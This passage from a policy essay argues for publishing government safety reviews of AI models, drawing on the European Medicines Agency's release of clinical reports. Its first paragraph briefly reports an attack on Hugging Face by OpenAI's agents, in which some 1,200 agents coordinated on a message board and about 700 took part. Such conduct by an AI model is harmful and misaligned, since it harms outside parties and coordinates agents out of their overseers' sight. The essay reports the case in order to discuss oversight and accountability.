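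Critics of secrecy argue that outsiders can't correct mistakes they can't see. Protect Democracy contrasts the secret framework with the response to July's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. About six weeks after the attack, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published an independent analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on a message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Other developers could use these reports to improve their defences, but they can't tell whether the government's reviews test for the same failure.

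The comparison is limited because the attack had already happened and OpenAI invited the outside investigators itself. Attackers may still be able to exploit a weakness that officials find before a model's release, so publishing it immediately could do harm. That risk justifies a delay until the developer has fixed the problem, but it seldom justifies permanent secrecy.

Favouritism is another concern. Londoño writes that people may suspect a company won approval through political connections, or lost it for lack of them. Allen (2026), writing for Protect Democracy in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, makes a similar case and says the administration has retaliated against AI companies before. Critics don't have to prove that any particular decision was corrupt, because if the criteria are secret, even an honest official can't show that a decision followed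 them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology warn that a lack of accountability will probably reduce public trust in the government. This prediction is plausible, but they don't offer a measurement to support it. Londoño goes further, arguing that evaluations exist to build trust and that a framework which raises more questions than it answers is "worse than no framework at all". That seems too strong. CAISI's confidential work on ChatGPT Agent led OpenAI to fix two serious flaws within a business day, which made users safer even if they had never heard of CAISI.

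In another U.S. Senate (2026) letter, a group of senators requested an unclassified explanation of the administration's policy on access to AI models, with a classified annex if necessary. Officials could report on individual models in the same way. The public document would give the conclusion, the test conditions and the main limitations, and the annex would contain the attack steps and intelligence. Most readers would have to trust that the annex supported the public document, but congressional staff with security clearances could check.

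### What Europe learned from publishing drug trials

Under a much more ambitious publication policy adopted in 2014, the European Medicines Agency publishes the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a new medicine. These reports, often thousands of pages long, describe how a company ran its trials and what it found. The agency published the first ones in October 2016. It publishes them after the decision on the medicine, including when an application fails or the company withdraws it.

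Companies can propose redactions to protect patients' identities or commercially confidential information, meaning unpublished information whose release could harm the company's legitimate economic interests. The company must justify each commercial redaction, and the agency makes the final decision, which the company can challenge in court. In the first year, the agency rejected most of the commercial redactions that companies proposed. Only about one in 10,000 of the 1.3 million published pages contained a commercial redaction. The agency's terms also forbid rivals from using the reports to get their own medicines approved.

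In 2020, the EU's highest court sided with the agency in a case about a clinical report requested under the EU's general access rules. It held that such reports aren't presumed confidential, so a company has to explain specifically how releasing a passage would harm it.

By then, the agency had suspended most new publication. It did so in 2018 to free up staff while preparing to move from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. It made an exception for Covid-19 medicines and resumed publishing more widely in September 2023, starting with medicines containing new active substances.

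The clearest lesson for AI is that companies ask for more secrecy than they can justify, so someone else should make the final decision on redactions. The agency could insist on this because companies need its approval to sell their medicines, as they do the FDA's. CAISI and UK AISI would instead need to agree on the rules with each developer before receiving anything.

The suspension also suggests that publishing could take more staff time than CAISI has, since an agency with far more staff couldn't keep it up during a difficult move. CAISI would be wise to promise a summary of a few pages for each review and save redacted reports for the models that matter most.

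The agency's experience is better evidence about commercial secrecy than about security. The European figures can't predict how much of a hacking evaluation officials could safely publish, because even one transcript of a successful break-in might help someone attack a computer, a risk that clinical reports rarely carry.

Its rules on timing and failed applications would transfer more easily. Before testing a model, CAISI could commit to publishing a summary within 60 days of the model's release, whatever the result, with extra time for any flaw the developer hasn't yet fixed. Neither side could then withhold a review because it disliked the outcome. For the model due out on March 1, the summary would appear by April 30.
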